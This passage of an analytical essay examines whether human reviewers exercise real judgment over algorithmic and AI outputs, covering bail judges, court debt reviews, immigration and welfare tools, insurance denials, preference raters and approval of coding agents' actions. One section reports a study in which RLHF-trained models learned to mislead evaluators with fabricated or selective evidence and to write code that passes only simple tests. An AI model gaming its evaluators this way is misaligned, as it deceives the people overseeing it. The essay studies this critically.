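The researchers formed 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine facts. In 956 pairs, swapping the physicians' decisions made no difference to the number of errors, because both patients received the same decision or had the same outcome. In the other 44, the physicians admitted one patient and discharged the other, and only one of the two turned out to need hospital care. The physicians admitted the patient who needed care in 42 of those pairs. If they had known only the nine facts, this would have been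 as unlikely as getting 42 heads in 44 coin tosses, so they almost certainly knew something else about the patients.

The physicians were still less accurate than a simple rule. Admitting everyone who scored above 1 would have been right for 60% of patients, while the physicians were right for 55%. They admitted many people who didn't need it, but missed slightly fewer of those who did. Comparing accuracy alone would have suggested that the physicians had nothing to contribute.

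The test can also distinguish the two reviewers in the 1,000-case example. If the model said "no" with the same confidence every time, any case can be paired with any other. When the reviewer overrode one output in a pair and accepted the other, a swap can change the number of errors. Among the swaps that do, 186 would add errors for each one that would remove them if the reviewer is the careful one. For the random reviewer, the ratio is 1 to 1. A reviewer who only ratifies accepts both outputs in every pair, so swapping changes nothing and the test finds no added knowledge.

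Suppose a third reviewer also overrides 60 outputs, but corrects 20 errors and spoils 40 right answers. That leaves 70 errors, compared with the model's 50. The test would still show that this reviewer knows something, because about 15 swaps would add errors for each one that removed them. One in three of the reviewer's overrides is correct, compared with 5% for someone guessing. The organisation could benefit by treating these overrides as a reason to check the case again instead of as final decisions.

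Admitting a patient can affect the outcome, which weakens the physicians' result. An urgent procedure to stop the bleeding counted as evidence that a patient needed hospital care, but admitted patients are more likely to get one than patients sent home. Some admissions may therefore have looked correct only because they led to the procedure. This problem is smaller because Alur and colleagues also counted patients who died or came back within 30 days, and because, as they note, a different specialist usually decided on the procedure. The method is also hard to use when a model has hundreds of inputs, because few cases will then be nearly identical.

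*Discretion in the Loop* (2025) extends this kind of test to college advisers, who choose which students to help. It finds signs that advisers used information unavailable to an algorithm, but warns that passing the test does not prove expertise. An adviser might correctly predict which students will struggle and still choose students whom advice can't help.

### Knowledge that would not change the decision

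In *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) argue that tests like this one measure the wrong thing for an organisation deciding where to use its reviewers. A reviewer's knowledge has practical value only if it would change what the organisation does.

Suppose a model gives a patient a 30% chance of having a disease. A radiologist looking at the scan sees a warning sign in a quarter of such patients. The sign raises the chance to 75%, and its absence lowers the chance to 15%. If treating a healthy patient is as bad as failing to treat a sick one, the hospital should treat anyone whose chance is above 50%. Without the radiologist, it treats none of these patients and is right 70% of the time. With the radiologist, it treats those who have the sign and is right 82.5% of the time.

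Now suppose the treatment is so dangerous that giving it to a healthy patient is five times as bad as withholding it from a sick one. The hospital should then treat only if the chance of disease is above five in six, or about 83%. The radiologist knows as much as before, but even the warning sign raises the chance only to 75%, so the radiologist's opinion cannot change the hospital's decision not to treat.

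Shah and colleagues call their measure *boundary regret*. For each thing the reviewer might report, they calculate how much the organisation would lose by keeping the model's choice instead of switching to the best one. They prove that the average of these losses equals the value of asking the reviewer. In the first case above, the loss is 50 percentage points of accuracy when the radiologist sees the sign and zero otherwise, so the average loss is 12.5 points.

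They then applied it to 500 chest X-rays, which an AI model and five radiologists checked for five conditions, giving 25 combinations of radiologist and condition. When false alarms and missed conditions were equally bad, radiologists who added more knowledge also tended to add more value to decisions. When false alarms were five times as bad, only 7 of the 25 combinations had any value. Even among the cases where a radiologist disagreed most strongly with the model, the radiologist's input had no estimated value in about 97%.

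Medicine more often has the opposite priority, because missing a disease is usually worse than a false alarm. When Shah and colleagues counted a missed disease as five times as bad as a false alarm, only 28% of strong disagreements had no value. Their most striking figure therefore depends on an unusual weighting of errors. They also calculated what an ideal decision-maker would do with the radiologists' opinions, and real hospitals may do less well.

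The same reasoning can help an organisation choose which cases to review. A case is worth reviewing if the model's estimate is close enough to the decision threshold for a reviewer to move it across. A model will need more review if its output is a poor guide to where it is wrong. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared AI agents that audited medical records and passed some cases to a person under a set policy. On their own, two of the agents were right 72.8% and 72.5% of the time. To reach a target of 76%, the first needed people to review 39% of its cases and the second 30%.

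### Bail judges and the outcomes nobody sees

All these measures require knowing how cases turned out, and often the decision prevents anyone from finding out. When a bail judge releases a defendant before trial, the court learns whether the defendant comes back and stays out of trouble, but if the judge detains the defendant, nobody learns what would have happened. A judge can therefore be proved wrong for overriding a recommendation to detain, but never for overriding a recommendation to release.

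Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, estimated the missing outcomes. They studied 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

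The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked how many would have got into trouble if the court had instead released the 80% with the lowest scores. This kept a strict judge from looking skilled just because they released fewer people. But the judge had detained some of those low-scoring defendants, so their outcomes were missing.

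To fill the gap, the researchers relied on the court's near-random assignment of judges to defendants arrested at the same time and place. Different judges therefore saw similar defendants but released different shares of them. Suppose that, among defendants below a certain score, judges who release 80% see 12% of those released get into trouble, and judges who release 90% see 14%. Extending that trend suggests that 16% would get into trouble if a judge released everyone. The researchers made estimates like this for many different scores. Without these estimates, the data would have been consistent with anywhere from none to 98% of the judges doing worse than the algorithm.

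One study found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they used their discretion. On average, the judges raised the share of released defendants who got into trouble by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15%. Nearly 70% would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm.

The better judges and the others overrode the algorithm at similar rates, at similar risk scores, and for defendants who looked similar on the facts the algorithm used. The difference in performance seems to have come from how they used facts the algorithm did not consider. In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the others gave more importance to demographic factors such as race. The others also put too much weight on details that predicted little, such as an address in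 another state.

Recent events also affected the weaker judges. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, they detained more of the low-risk defendants who came before them. This did not detectably reduce trouble among those they released.

Both groups of judges had much the same contextual information. Judges usually decided before the hearing, from a written report that listed the defendant's charges, housing and any special concerns raised by court staff. Having facts that the algorithm lacked was not enough to improve decisions, since most judges used those facts in a way that made their decisions worse.

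These results depend on the extrapolation being sound and on judges trying to prevent the kinds of trouble that the researchers counted. By law, the judges could consider nothing else, and the results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates or only new arrests. The researchers could estimate what share of judges beat the algorithm, but their estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise to show which ones did, so the court still could not simply reserve overrides for its best judges.

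## What do the records of deployed systems show?

The bail study was possible because the researchers could compare the algorithm's recommendation with the judge's decision in each case. Few organisations publish comparable records of their review steps. The available figures mostly show staff accepting nearly every output, sometimes within seconds, but they rarely show how many of those outputs were wrong. The best evidence on that point comes from a court in Los Angeles where the reviewers had no AI.

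### Debt cases that nobody contests

When a creditor sues over a debt and the defendant doesn't respond, the court can grant a default judgment, which lets the creditor collect. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) examines how well the Superior Court of Los Angeles County checks requests for these judgments. Defendants respond in only 6% of the court's debt collection cases, so its staff are usually the only people who might notice a defect in a request.

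The staff review as many as 30,000 requests a year. The researchers divided the hours the court's lawyers spend on this work by the number of requests and estimated that each gets about four minutes. In that time a lawyer has to verify more than a dozen requirements in a file that averages 55 pages, which leaves less than five seconds per page if they read all of it.

The researchers worked with the court's judges and lawyers to write detailed instructions for checking a case. Three trained law students then checked each of 188 cases filed in 2023 and 2024. They took about 14 minutes per case, and the majority view counted as correct. The court had granted a default judgment in all 188. According to the students, 4% had a defect that should have led to rejection, such as a debt too old to sue over or no proof that the company suing owned the debt. In 10% the creditor had asked for too much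 money, and 32% had errors that the creditor should have corrected first.

Those percentages can't show how often the court catches a defect, because the researchers chose about half of the cases from judgments the court had already granted. They drew the others at random from all requests, whatever the court had decided. In that sample of 92 cases, 6 had a defect serious enough for rejection, and the court had rejected none on those grounds. (One sentence in the paper gives the sample as 96, which would hardly change the rate.)

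The court therefore agreed with the creditor 92 times. It was right not to reject 86 of those requests and wrong not to reject the other 6, but a log of its decisions would record all 92 as approvals. The six misses also suggest that the staff usually overlooked such defects. If they normally caught half, they would miss six in a row only once in 64 times. Even if they caught 39%, they would do so only about once in 20.

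A lawyer who missed a defect may still have read the file. With only four minutes, the lawyer may have looked for the proof of ownership and misread it. Some of the defects are also debatable, since the students agreed with each other only 88% of the time on whether a debt was too old and its last payment properly documented.

The lawyers had no recommendation from a model to defer to, so automation bias can't explain what they missed. Long files, little time and no opponent to point out errors may be enough to explain it. An organisation that introduces AI and then finds its staff approving nearly everything should check what share they approved before.

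### The same review with an AI assistant

Worledge and colleagues also used the language model GPT-4.1 to build an assistant for this work. It recommends whether to treat each requirement as satisfied and highlights the supporting passages in the file. They tested it on 66 law students, who first had 80 minutes of training. In half of the experiment's conditions, the only difference was whether students saw the recommendations. Each student had 12 cases and at most ten minutes for each, and the researchers compared 204 case reviews from each group.

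Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and took 26% less time. The difference of 12.8 seconds implies that each requirement took about 49 seconds without the assistant and 37 with it. All seven requirements together would take nearly six minutes without the assistant and a little over four with it.

The effect on whole cases was less even. These counts follow from the percentages in the paper:

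| | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| **Serious defects caught, out of 11** | 8 | 9 |
| **Cases wrongly rejected for a serious defect, out of 193** | about 35 | about 17 |
| **Excessive claims caught, out of 18** | 11 | 17 |

The assistant helped students catch only one more of the most serious defects. Its clearest benefits were halving the number of sound cases they rejected and helping them notice when a creditor had asked for too much.

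The students who worked without AI still caught 8 of 11 serious defects, whereas the court had caught none of 6. The comparison is rough because the court and the students did not review the same set of cases under the same conditions. The students had more time than the court's lawyers and an explicit checklist, and they may have looked harder for faults because they were in a study. But the results suggest that the court might catch many more defects if it gave its lawyers a checklist and a few more minutes, with or without AI.

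Students with the assistant corrected most of its mistakes, but they also accepted some that students without it had avoided. On six of the seven requirements, they were slightly more accurate than the assistant alone, though the differences could be due to chance. On the seventh, checking whether the creditor's request matched the original complaint, they were less accurate than the assistant (91% versus 93%).

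The experiment favoured approval in one way, because the website marked unfinished requirements as satisfied when a student ran out of time. The session lasted only four hours, too short for students to learn how the assistant tends to behave or to grow careless with it. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study with the court.

### When only a rejection needs a reason

The UK Home Office has published no figures like these for IPIC, its tool for recommending immigration actions, but documents show how officials accept or reject its recommendations. Privacy International complained about the tool to the Information Commissioner on 18 August 2025. The group's summary, *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government*, says that officials must explain rejecting a recommendation but not accepting one, and that they have less time to revise an acceptance than a rejection.

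If reading a recommendation takes two minutes and writing a reason for rejecting it takes three more, an official who accepts 100 recommendations needs 200 minutes, and one who rejects 20 of the 100 needs 260. The second official falls behind even if nobody tells officials to agree with the tool.

The Home Office's requirement that officials give written reasons for rejections may show managers where a rule goes wrong and discourage careless overrides. But managers who read only those reasons will learn nothing about mistaken acceptances. The department also checks its rules and data every year with a random sample, according to the ICO ruling of November 2024. As the department described it, this check tests the tool, not the officials' decisions to accept.

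According to the ruling, accepting a recommendation doesn't put it into effect, because an official must still enter the action in a separate casework system. This step provides another chance to notice an error, but only if the official reconsiders the case rather than simply copying the action across.

Privacy International's complaint covers a second tool, which the Home Office uses in its three-monthly reviews of people on immigration bail who wear GPS ankle tags. The tool recommends whether each person should keep the tag or switch to a device that isn't fitted to the body. According to the group, officials can only accept or reject the recommendation, and an automatic "harm score" sets the minimum time on the tag. Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* reports that officials used the tool in more than 1,700 reviews over 80 days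 in 2023. That is about 21 a day, but we can't tell how long each review took without knowing how many officials shared the work.

Computer Weekly also reported that the Commissioner was investigating the complaint. Privacy International was still waiting for a decision when it wrote *Analysis of the Disclosures following the ICO Enforcement Notice*, after a new immigration law passed in December 2025. Its case page, *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, listed no outcome in May 2026. In October 2026, *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026), a report for the campaigning Open Rights Group, included IPIC among the tools the government was trying out or using.

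To show that officials accept too often, someone would need the acceptance rate and a check of a sample of accepted cases.

### Spain's risk scores for women who report violence

Spain has a figure for how often police accept the risk scores from VioGén, a system that estimates whether a woman who has reported a violent partner is in danger of further violence. Her risk level determines her protection. According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*, officers discreetly check on a woman with a low score from time to time, while a woman with the highest score gets an alarm button. Officers can raise a score by hand if they think the danger is greater.

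AlgorithmWatch cites a 2014 study in which officers kept the automatic score in 95% of cases. The same figure appears in Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an outside audit by an organisation that studies the effects of algorithms, and in The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), which attributes it to Spanish officials. The later reports may rely on the same 2014 study, so they may not be independent confirmation. The Markup's *Police are looking to algorithms to predict domestic violence* (2022) also cautions that Eticas had limited data.

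The outcomes of VioGén's ratings are better documented than the human reviews of them. The Star reports Interior Ministry figures showing that 8% of the women whom VioGén rated at negligible risk, and 14% of those it rated at low risk, later reported further harm. Since 2007, current or former partners had killed at least 247 women whom the system had assessed. The New York Times looked at a judicial review of 98 of those killings and found that VioGén had rated 55 of the women at negligible or low risk.

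The 56% is not a failure rate. If, for example, 80% of all the women assessed were in the two lowest categories, women in the higher categories would have been about three times as likely to be killed, and the score would have distinguished women at higher risk from those at lower risk to some extent. Police protection may also have saved some of the women with high scores, which would make the score look worse than it was.

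The 55 deaths also don't show how well officers reviewed the scores. Measuring that would require going through the files and counting the cases in which an officer had evidence of greater danger but left the score unchanged. The 95% includes decisions by officers who had no such evidence as well as by officers who ignored it.

Juan José López Ossorio, a psychologist who has helped run VioGén since its early years, told AlgorithmWatch that the formula was simple and gave more weight to factors that research had linked to repeated violence, but he declined to disclose it. He has argued that experienced officers tend to trust the tool and that it reduces the bias in their judgment. Published research on VioGén has been fairly positive, but The Markup notes that critics object to how closely the researchers worked with the government on the tool. Eticas offered the ministry a free, confidential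 internal audit several times from 2018 onwards, but the ministry did not accept.

The Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025) has since set out a new protocol for the system. The new version, VioGén 2, has no "negligible" category, according to El Periódico de Ceuta's *Incremento en la protección policial a madres víctimas de violencia de género*. An officer who accepts a score without thinking can therefore no longer leave a woman in that category. This could reduce the harm from ratification even if officers examine the scores no more closely than before.

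In March 2026 the regional government of Madrid asked for a review of the new version's risk protocols and said that three of the last four women killed in the region had a low-risk rating (Comunidad de Madrid, 2026). Four deaths are too few to compare the new version with the old one, and the 95% figure comes from the old version.

### Poland's profiles of the unemployed

Polish labour offices accepted an even larger share of their system's outputs. From 2014, a clerk interviewed each unemployed person and entered the answers into a computer, which assigned one of three profiles. The profile determined what help the person could get, and people with the third profile could get very little. Clerks could change the profile, but according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, they did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases.

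The government had described the profile as advisory. Panoptykon's researchers thought clerks rarely changed it because they had little time, worried about their supervisors' reaction or believed that the computer was more objective. In a 2018 audit by Poland's Supreme Audit Office, 44% of the labour offices surveyed said profiling was of no use in their daily work. Some clerks may therefore have left the profiles alone despite a low opinion of the system, as the Greek teachers did with AI marks they distrusted.

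The low rate of changes may also understate the clerks' influence. A clerk who wanted a particular profile could phrase a question to encourage a certain answer or choose how to record a doubtful one. The computer would then produce that profile, and the clerk would have no reason to override it. How often this happened is unknown, but it is possible in any system where the reviewer also enters the data.

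Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the scheme in 2018, and the government ended it in December 2019.

### Denying claims in batches

The lowest figure for time spent per case comes from a ProPublica investigation of the US health insurer Cigna, published in March 2023. Cigna's PxDx system compared the test or treatment on a claim with the patient's diagnosis, and flagged the claim if the two didn't match the company's list. A company doctor then signed the denial. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, at an average of 1.2 seconds each.

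At that speed, 300,000 denials take about 100 hours of work. Doctors signed the denials in batches, so the average doesn't mean that they looked at each claim for a second. One former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that it took ten seconds to sign 50. A doctor who submits 50 denials together may not have looked at most of them.

A short review time usually doesn't show whether the reviewer exercised judgment, because an expert may need only a moment for an easy case. The Los Angeles lawyers' four minutes were short for a 55-page file but long enough to check something. The doctors who signed a batch of denials in seconds could not have read the patients' records, so these denials are about as close to pure ratification as any published case. They may still have been correct under the terms of the insurance.

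Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was a simple sorting tool that did not use AI, that it covered low-cost tests and procedures, and that the review took place after treatment and so could not prevent it. Patients could still have to pay the bill. Some sued in July 2023, and in March 2025 a federal judge in California let part of the case go ahead.

Another insurer used targets to pressure staff. NaviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth, used an algorithm to predict how long older patients would need rehabilitation in a nursing home. In November 2023 the health news site STAT reported that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 3% of the predicted length, and later within 1%, which is less than five hours for a predicted stay of 20 days.

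An employee who knew that a patient lived alone and couldn't yet climb stairs therefore had a reason not to use that knowledge. UnitedHealth said the prediction was only a guide and did not decide coverage. Patients' families sued in 2023 and alleged that the algorithm had an error rate of 90%. They based that figure on how often patients won their appeals, but very few patients appealed. Those who did probably had unusually strong cases, so the figure is weak evidence about the rest. In February 2025, a judge allowed the claims for breach of contract to continue.

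### Staff who disagreed with the model

Some reviewers often disagree with a model. Eisemann and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied 12 German screening sites between 2021 and 2023. Two radiologists read each mammogram. In the group that used AI, the software labelled more than half of the images normal in advance. If a radiologist called an image normal but the software rated it highly suspicious, the radiologist received an alert to look again.

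The software raised this alert for 3,959 women, and radiologists accepted it for 1,077 of them, or 27%. Doctors eventually found cancer in 204 of those 1,077 women. The radiologists also overrode the software when it labeled images "normal". They sent 8,032 women with such images for further discussion, called 1,905 back for more tests and found 20 cancers.

The radiologists were clearly not just ratifying the software's predictions. Nearly 99% of the women they called back despite a "normal" label did not have cancer, but the other 20 had cancers that the software had missed. The radiologists also dismissed 73% of the software's alerts. Whether they were right to do so is harder to say, because a woman whose radiologist dismissed the alert would usually have had no further tests at the time. Several of the researchers also worked for Vara, the company that makes the software.

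Allegheny County's call screeners are the clearest case of staff correcting a faulty tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the screeners were less likely to follow scores that the software fault had made wrong, even when overriding them required a supervisor's approval. So making it harder to override a tool than to accept its output, as the Home Office did, doesn't always stop staff from overriding it.

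The screeners could also compare the score with the caller's account and the county's records. A screener who saw a low score beside a long history of serious reports had reason to doubt the score, even without knowing about the fault.

A later study suggests that the staff also changed who was investigated. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng and colleagues (2022) estimated that if the county had followed the tool alone, the shares of Black and white children whose cases it investigated would have differed by 20 percentage points. With the workers' decisions, the gap was 9 points. The comparison is hypothetical, because the county never meant the score to decide alone. A smaller gap doesn't prove that the individual decisions were more accurate.

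### When the score is the ceremonial part

In some US criminal courts, managers promoted risk-assessment tools as a way to make decisions more objective, but judges and prosecutors often ignored the scores. The sociologist Angèle Christin reported this in *Algorithms in Practice* (2017), after observing courts and interviewing their staff. Some judges and prosecutors criticised the scores openly, and one former prosecutor preferred to look at what a defendant had done. Probation officers, who filled in the forms, sometimes adjusted the answers to get the score they thought a defendant should have.

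Meyer and Rowan's theory of formal structures fits these courts well, except that the ceremonial structure is the tool rather than the human review. A court can tell the public that it uses a scientific instrument while its judges decide much as they did before. An outsider who saw a score in every file might conclude that judges deferred to it. If the probation officer had also adjusted the score to match the court's likely decision, the agreement rate would be high because of that adjustment.

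Christin's evidence comes from observation and interviews, so it can't show how much the scores affected decisions overall. A judge who claims to ignore a score may still be influenced by it. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), the legal scholar Megan Stevenson used data from Kentucky to measure the effect of a risk score. A 2011 law there required judges to consider the score when setting bail. Judges changed their practice a lot at first, but the share of defendants they released rose only a little, and over time they returned to their earlier habits.

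Judges responded to the tool soon after the law came in but much less a few years later, so a study's result would have depended on when it measured them. The 2014 figure for VioGén and the four-hour experiment in Los Angeles each cover only one period, so neither can show whether people's use of a system lasts.

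## Do people judge AI work when they rate it for training or approve an agent's actions?

AI companies also rely on human review to train their models and supervise them in use. During training, people called preference raters or annotators compare a model's answers, and their choices shape its later behaviour. Once the model is in use, users approve commands before it runs them, and engineers approve the code it has written. Raters who accept wrong answers can make a model more likely to give similar answers to everyone, whereas an official who accepts a wrong risk score makes one bad decision.

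### How ratings become a reward

The best-known method of training on people's preferences is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF:

1. The model writes two answers to the same question.
2. A rater picks the better one.
3. The company uses many such choices to train a second model, the *reward model*, which gives every answer a score.
4. The company adjusts the original model so that its answers score higher.

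In the standard version, the scores of two answers, *r*(A) and *r*(B), predict how often raters will prefer A:

- probability of preferring A = e^*r*(A) / (e^*r*(A) + e^*r*(B))

If raters choose answer A over answer B four times out of five, the reward model learns to score A about 1.4 points higher. The formula doesn't measure whether A is true. If raters chose A for its confident tone, a confident tone earns a higher score, and the original model learns to use one more often.

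In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training has this effect. They trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, then asked people to judge outputs from before and after the training. The 35 people judging the reading answers had three minutes for each. The ten students judging the programs had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

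The researchers trained the reading model in two ways. One reward model learned from people's judgments of similar answers, and the other from a public website where users compare chatbots. In all three set-ups the models' accuracy barely changed, but evaluators approved more of their work:

| | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reading, judgments of similar answers** | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
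| **Reading, public comparisons** | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| **Programming** | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

Each reading question had two possible answers, so evaluators who were wrong 58.5% of the time did worse than random guessing. The reading model had learned to support wrong answers with invented or selective evidence.

For programming, the researchers simulated the raters. In a pilot study, people had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. The model learned to write programs that passed simple tests but failed harder ones, and its programs became less readable.

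These evaluators exercised judgment. They read passages, ran tests and rejected some outputs, but the training had favoured outputs whose errors their checks would miss. Both models were small and are now old, and the evaluators worked under time limits, so the percentages are a poor guide to how experts with plenty of time would judge a current model.

### Checking the raters

*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines how a company can tell which raters are careful. It cites reports that more than 20% of the labels in many preference datasets are unreliable. One common check is a *seeded case*, a case with a known right answer placed among real ones. This works well when raters label photographs of cats and dogs, but less well when they compare a chatbot's answers, because two careful people may prefer different ones. The company can't identify careless raters from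 the finished model's quality either, because the model is trained on the combined work of many people.

Liu and colleagues compare two other ways a company can check a rater's work. It can measure how often the rater agrees with an expert, or how consistent the rater's own answers are, for example by asking the same question twice. They assume that a careful rater reports a real preference and a careless one picks at random.

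Suppose that in every pair of answers, 70% of careful people would prefer the same one. A careful rater will then agree with an expert 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), and a careless rater will agree 50% of the time. Because the difference is so small, the company would need about 240 comparisons to recognise four in five careful raters while mistaking only one in twenty careless raters for careful ones. If careful raters repeat their own answers 90% of the time, eight repeated questions would give the same accuracy.

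Checking whether raters repeat their own ratings can therefore be a much cheaper way to find people who aren't reading, but it misses those who read the answers and are regularly persuaded by the wrong things. A rater who always picks the longer answer is perfectly consistent, and teaches the model to write long answers. Raters may also look consistent because they remember their first ratings.

### Approving what an agent does

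An *agent* is an AI system that can take actions, such as running commands or editing files. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked users to approve each action by default. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from early 2026, reports that users accepted 93% of these approval requests and warns of "approval fatigue". Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published in August 2026, puts the figure at 97%.

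Most commands are harmless, so a careful user would also approve nearly all of them. To find out whether people were checking, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and gave them a coding task. Partway through, Anthropic planted a clearly dangerous command in one permission request. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the request came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more others.

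For most of these testers, approval didn't depend on what the command was, which is close to pure ratification. But they were working in a test environment, where a bad command couldn't damage anything of their own. People might check more carefully when their own files are at risk, or approve faster when they have a deadline. Some of the fall from 17% to 5% may also be because testers who got through 50 requests differed from those who stopped earlier.

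Anthropic published the experiment to support replacing most of these requests with an automatic classifier, which blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. A classifier could score well on that measure by blocking everything, but Anthropic's earlier post reported that an earlier version blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions by its own staff. That version also missed 17% of a small set of real dangerous actions, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

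The same users who approved 97% of individual requests rejected 39% of the plans that Claude showed them before starting work. A plan is easier to judge than a command because it describes the whole task, and users know what they want done. Some users probably rejected a plan because they had changed their minds, not because they had found an error. Even so, users seem to exercise more judgment over the agent's plan than over each step. In a separate analysis of about 400,000 sessions, Anthropic found that people typically made most of the planning decisions and Claude made most of the decisions about how to carry them out. Mambila diviners also had more say in choosing the questions than in reading the cards.

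The 97% covers only the requests that users still receive. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without their approval. The figure could therefore leave out people who found the requests pointless.

Experienced users are more likely to turn off approval requests. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for new users.

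Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users stop approving every step and watch for trouble instead. That is plausible, but someone who approves each step has little need to interrupt, so the rise in interruptions doesn't prove that experienced users catch more errors. About a third of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The comparison is also between different people, and those who completed 750 sessions within a few months were probably unusually keen on the product.

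People were also less involved in harder tasks. Among actions taken through Anthropic's programming interface, people had some form of involvement in 87% of those for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but 67% of those for highly complex tasks. Anthropic points out that approving every step of a long task is impractical. However, a mistake in a long task may be harder to notice afterwards.

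### Code that nobody has time to read

Programmers usually propose changes to a shared project through a *pull request*, which others can review before accepting it. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests written by AI agents on the code-sharing site GitHub. Of these, 61% had no recorded review, and only 16% had a human reviewer.

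Those figures look alarming until one compares them with code written by people. Duma and colleagues also looked at the projects that had both kinds of pull request. These percentages follow from their counts:

| | AI-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| **Any recorded review** | 71% | 65% |
| **At least one human reviewer** | 30% | 31% |
| **Only human reviewers** | 6% | 17% |
| **Human comments that instruct an AI agent** | 26% | 2% |

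In these projects, people helped review AI-written code about as often as human-written code, but they did different things in those reviews. On AI-written code, about a quarter of their comments were instructions to an agent, such as to fix a failed test. A person might give that instruction after reading the code closely or after seeing only that the test had failed. Many of the other comments may not involve much judgment either, since the researchers counted a bare "lgtm" ("looks good to me") as human review.

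GitHub's records can also miss careful reading. A developer may study a change and accept it without commenting, or check the agent's code before submitting it. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that studies of such records reveal little about how individual reviewers assess AI-written changes.

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) found that when human reviewers discussed AI-written code, they exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments than they did on human-written code. The study covered 278,790 review conversations, according to *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026). The extra rounds might reflect closer scrutiny or code that needed more corrections.

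Anthropic faces the same problem with its own code. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (March 2026) described code review at the company as a bottleneck and said that many pull requests got "skims rather than deep reads". After the company added a team of AI reviewers, the share of pull requests with substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. Since the AI reviewers wrote comments of their own, the increase doesn't show that people read more closely.

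ITPro's *Anthropic says 'code review has become a bottleneck'* reports that engineers marked fewer than 1% of the AI reviewers' findings as incorrect. That is weak evidence that the rest were correct, because an engineer who ignores a finding also leaves it unmarked. In the projects that Zhong and colleagues studied, developers adopted 16.6% of the code changes that AI reviewers suggested, compared with 56.5% of those that people suggested.

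Code output has since grown much further. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026), citing the company's stock-market prospectus, reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026. From July to September, the average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. The Decoder had reported an eightfold increase for the second quarter, so either output rose very fast or the two figures count code differently.

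Suppose that in 2024 each engineer spent half an hour a day reviewing one colleague's daily output of code. At the same reading speed, reviewing 45 times as much code would take more than 22 hours a day. Engineers must therefore be reading faster, reading only part of the code or leaving much of the reading to AI. The 90% figure doesn't show which, because it only covers who wrote the code. Anthropic also wrote in the prospectus that it doesn't expect to be able to let Claude build successive generations of models safely without meaningful human supervision or understanding.

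*The End of Code Review* (2026), a position paper, argues that human approval of AI-written code becomes a rubber stamp because the code looks right, the tests pass and real scrutiny takes too much effort. It proposes that an independent agent review the code and that people step in only when an agent is unsure or a change is especially risky. The paper is right that people can't read everything, but the second agent may not be independent, because two agents built on the same model could overlook the same mistakes.

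An AI's review doesn't necessarily help the people who read it, either. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which expert developers saw reviews written by a language model. The developers found additional minor problems but no additional serious ones, and they saved no time. The AI's comments had redirected their attention. The study didn't test an agent reviewing alone, which might do better or worse.

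### What a mechanical check can settle

An engineer who approves code after reading it relies on attention, which can lapse. A mechanical check, such as a test the code must pass, works as well on the hundredth change of the day as on the first. But it covers only what somebody thought to test. The programming model in Wen's experiment learned to pass two simple tests with programs that didn't work.

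A computer-checked mathematical proof leaves much less room for error. The author writes the proof in a formal language, and a program such as Lean accepts it only if every step follows from the rules. If a wrong plus or minus sign breaks the argument, the check fails, however convincing the surrounding text is.

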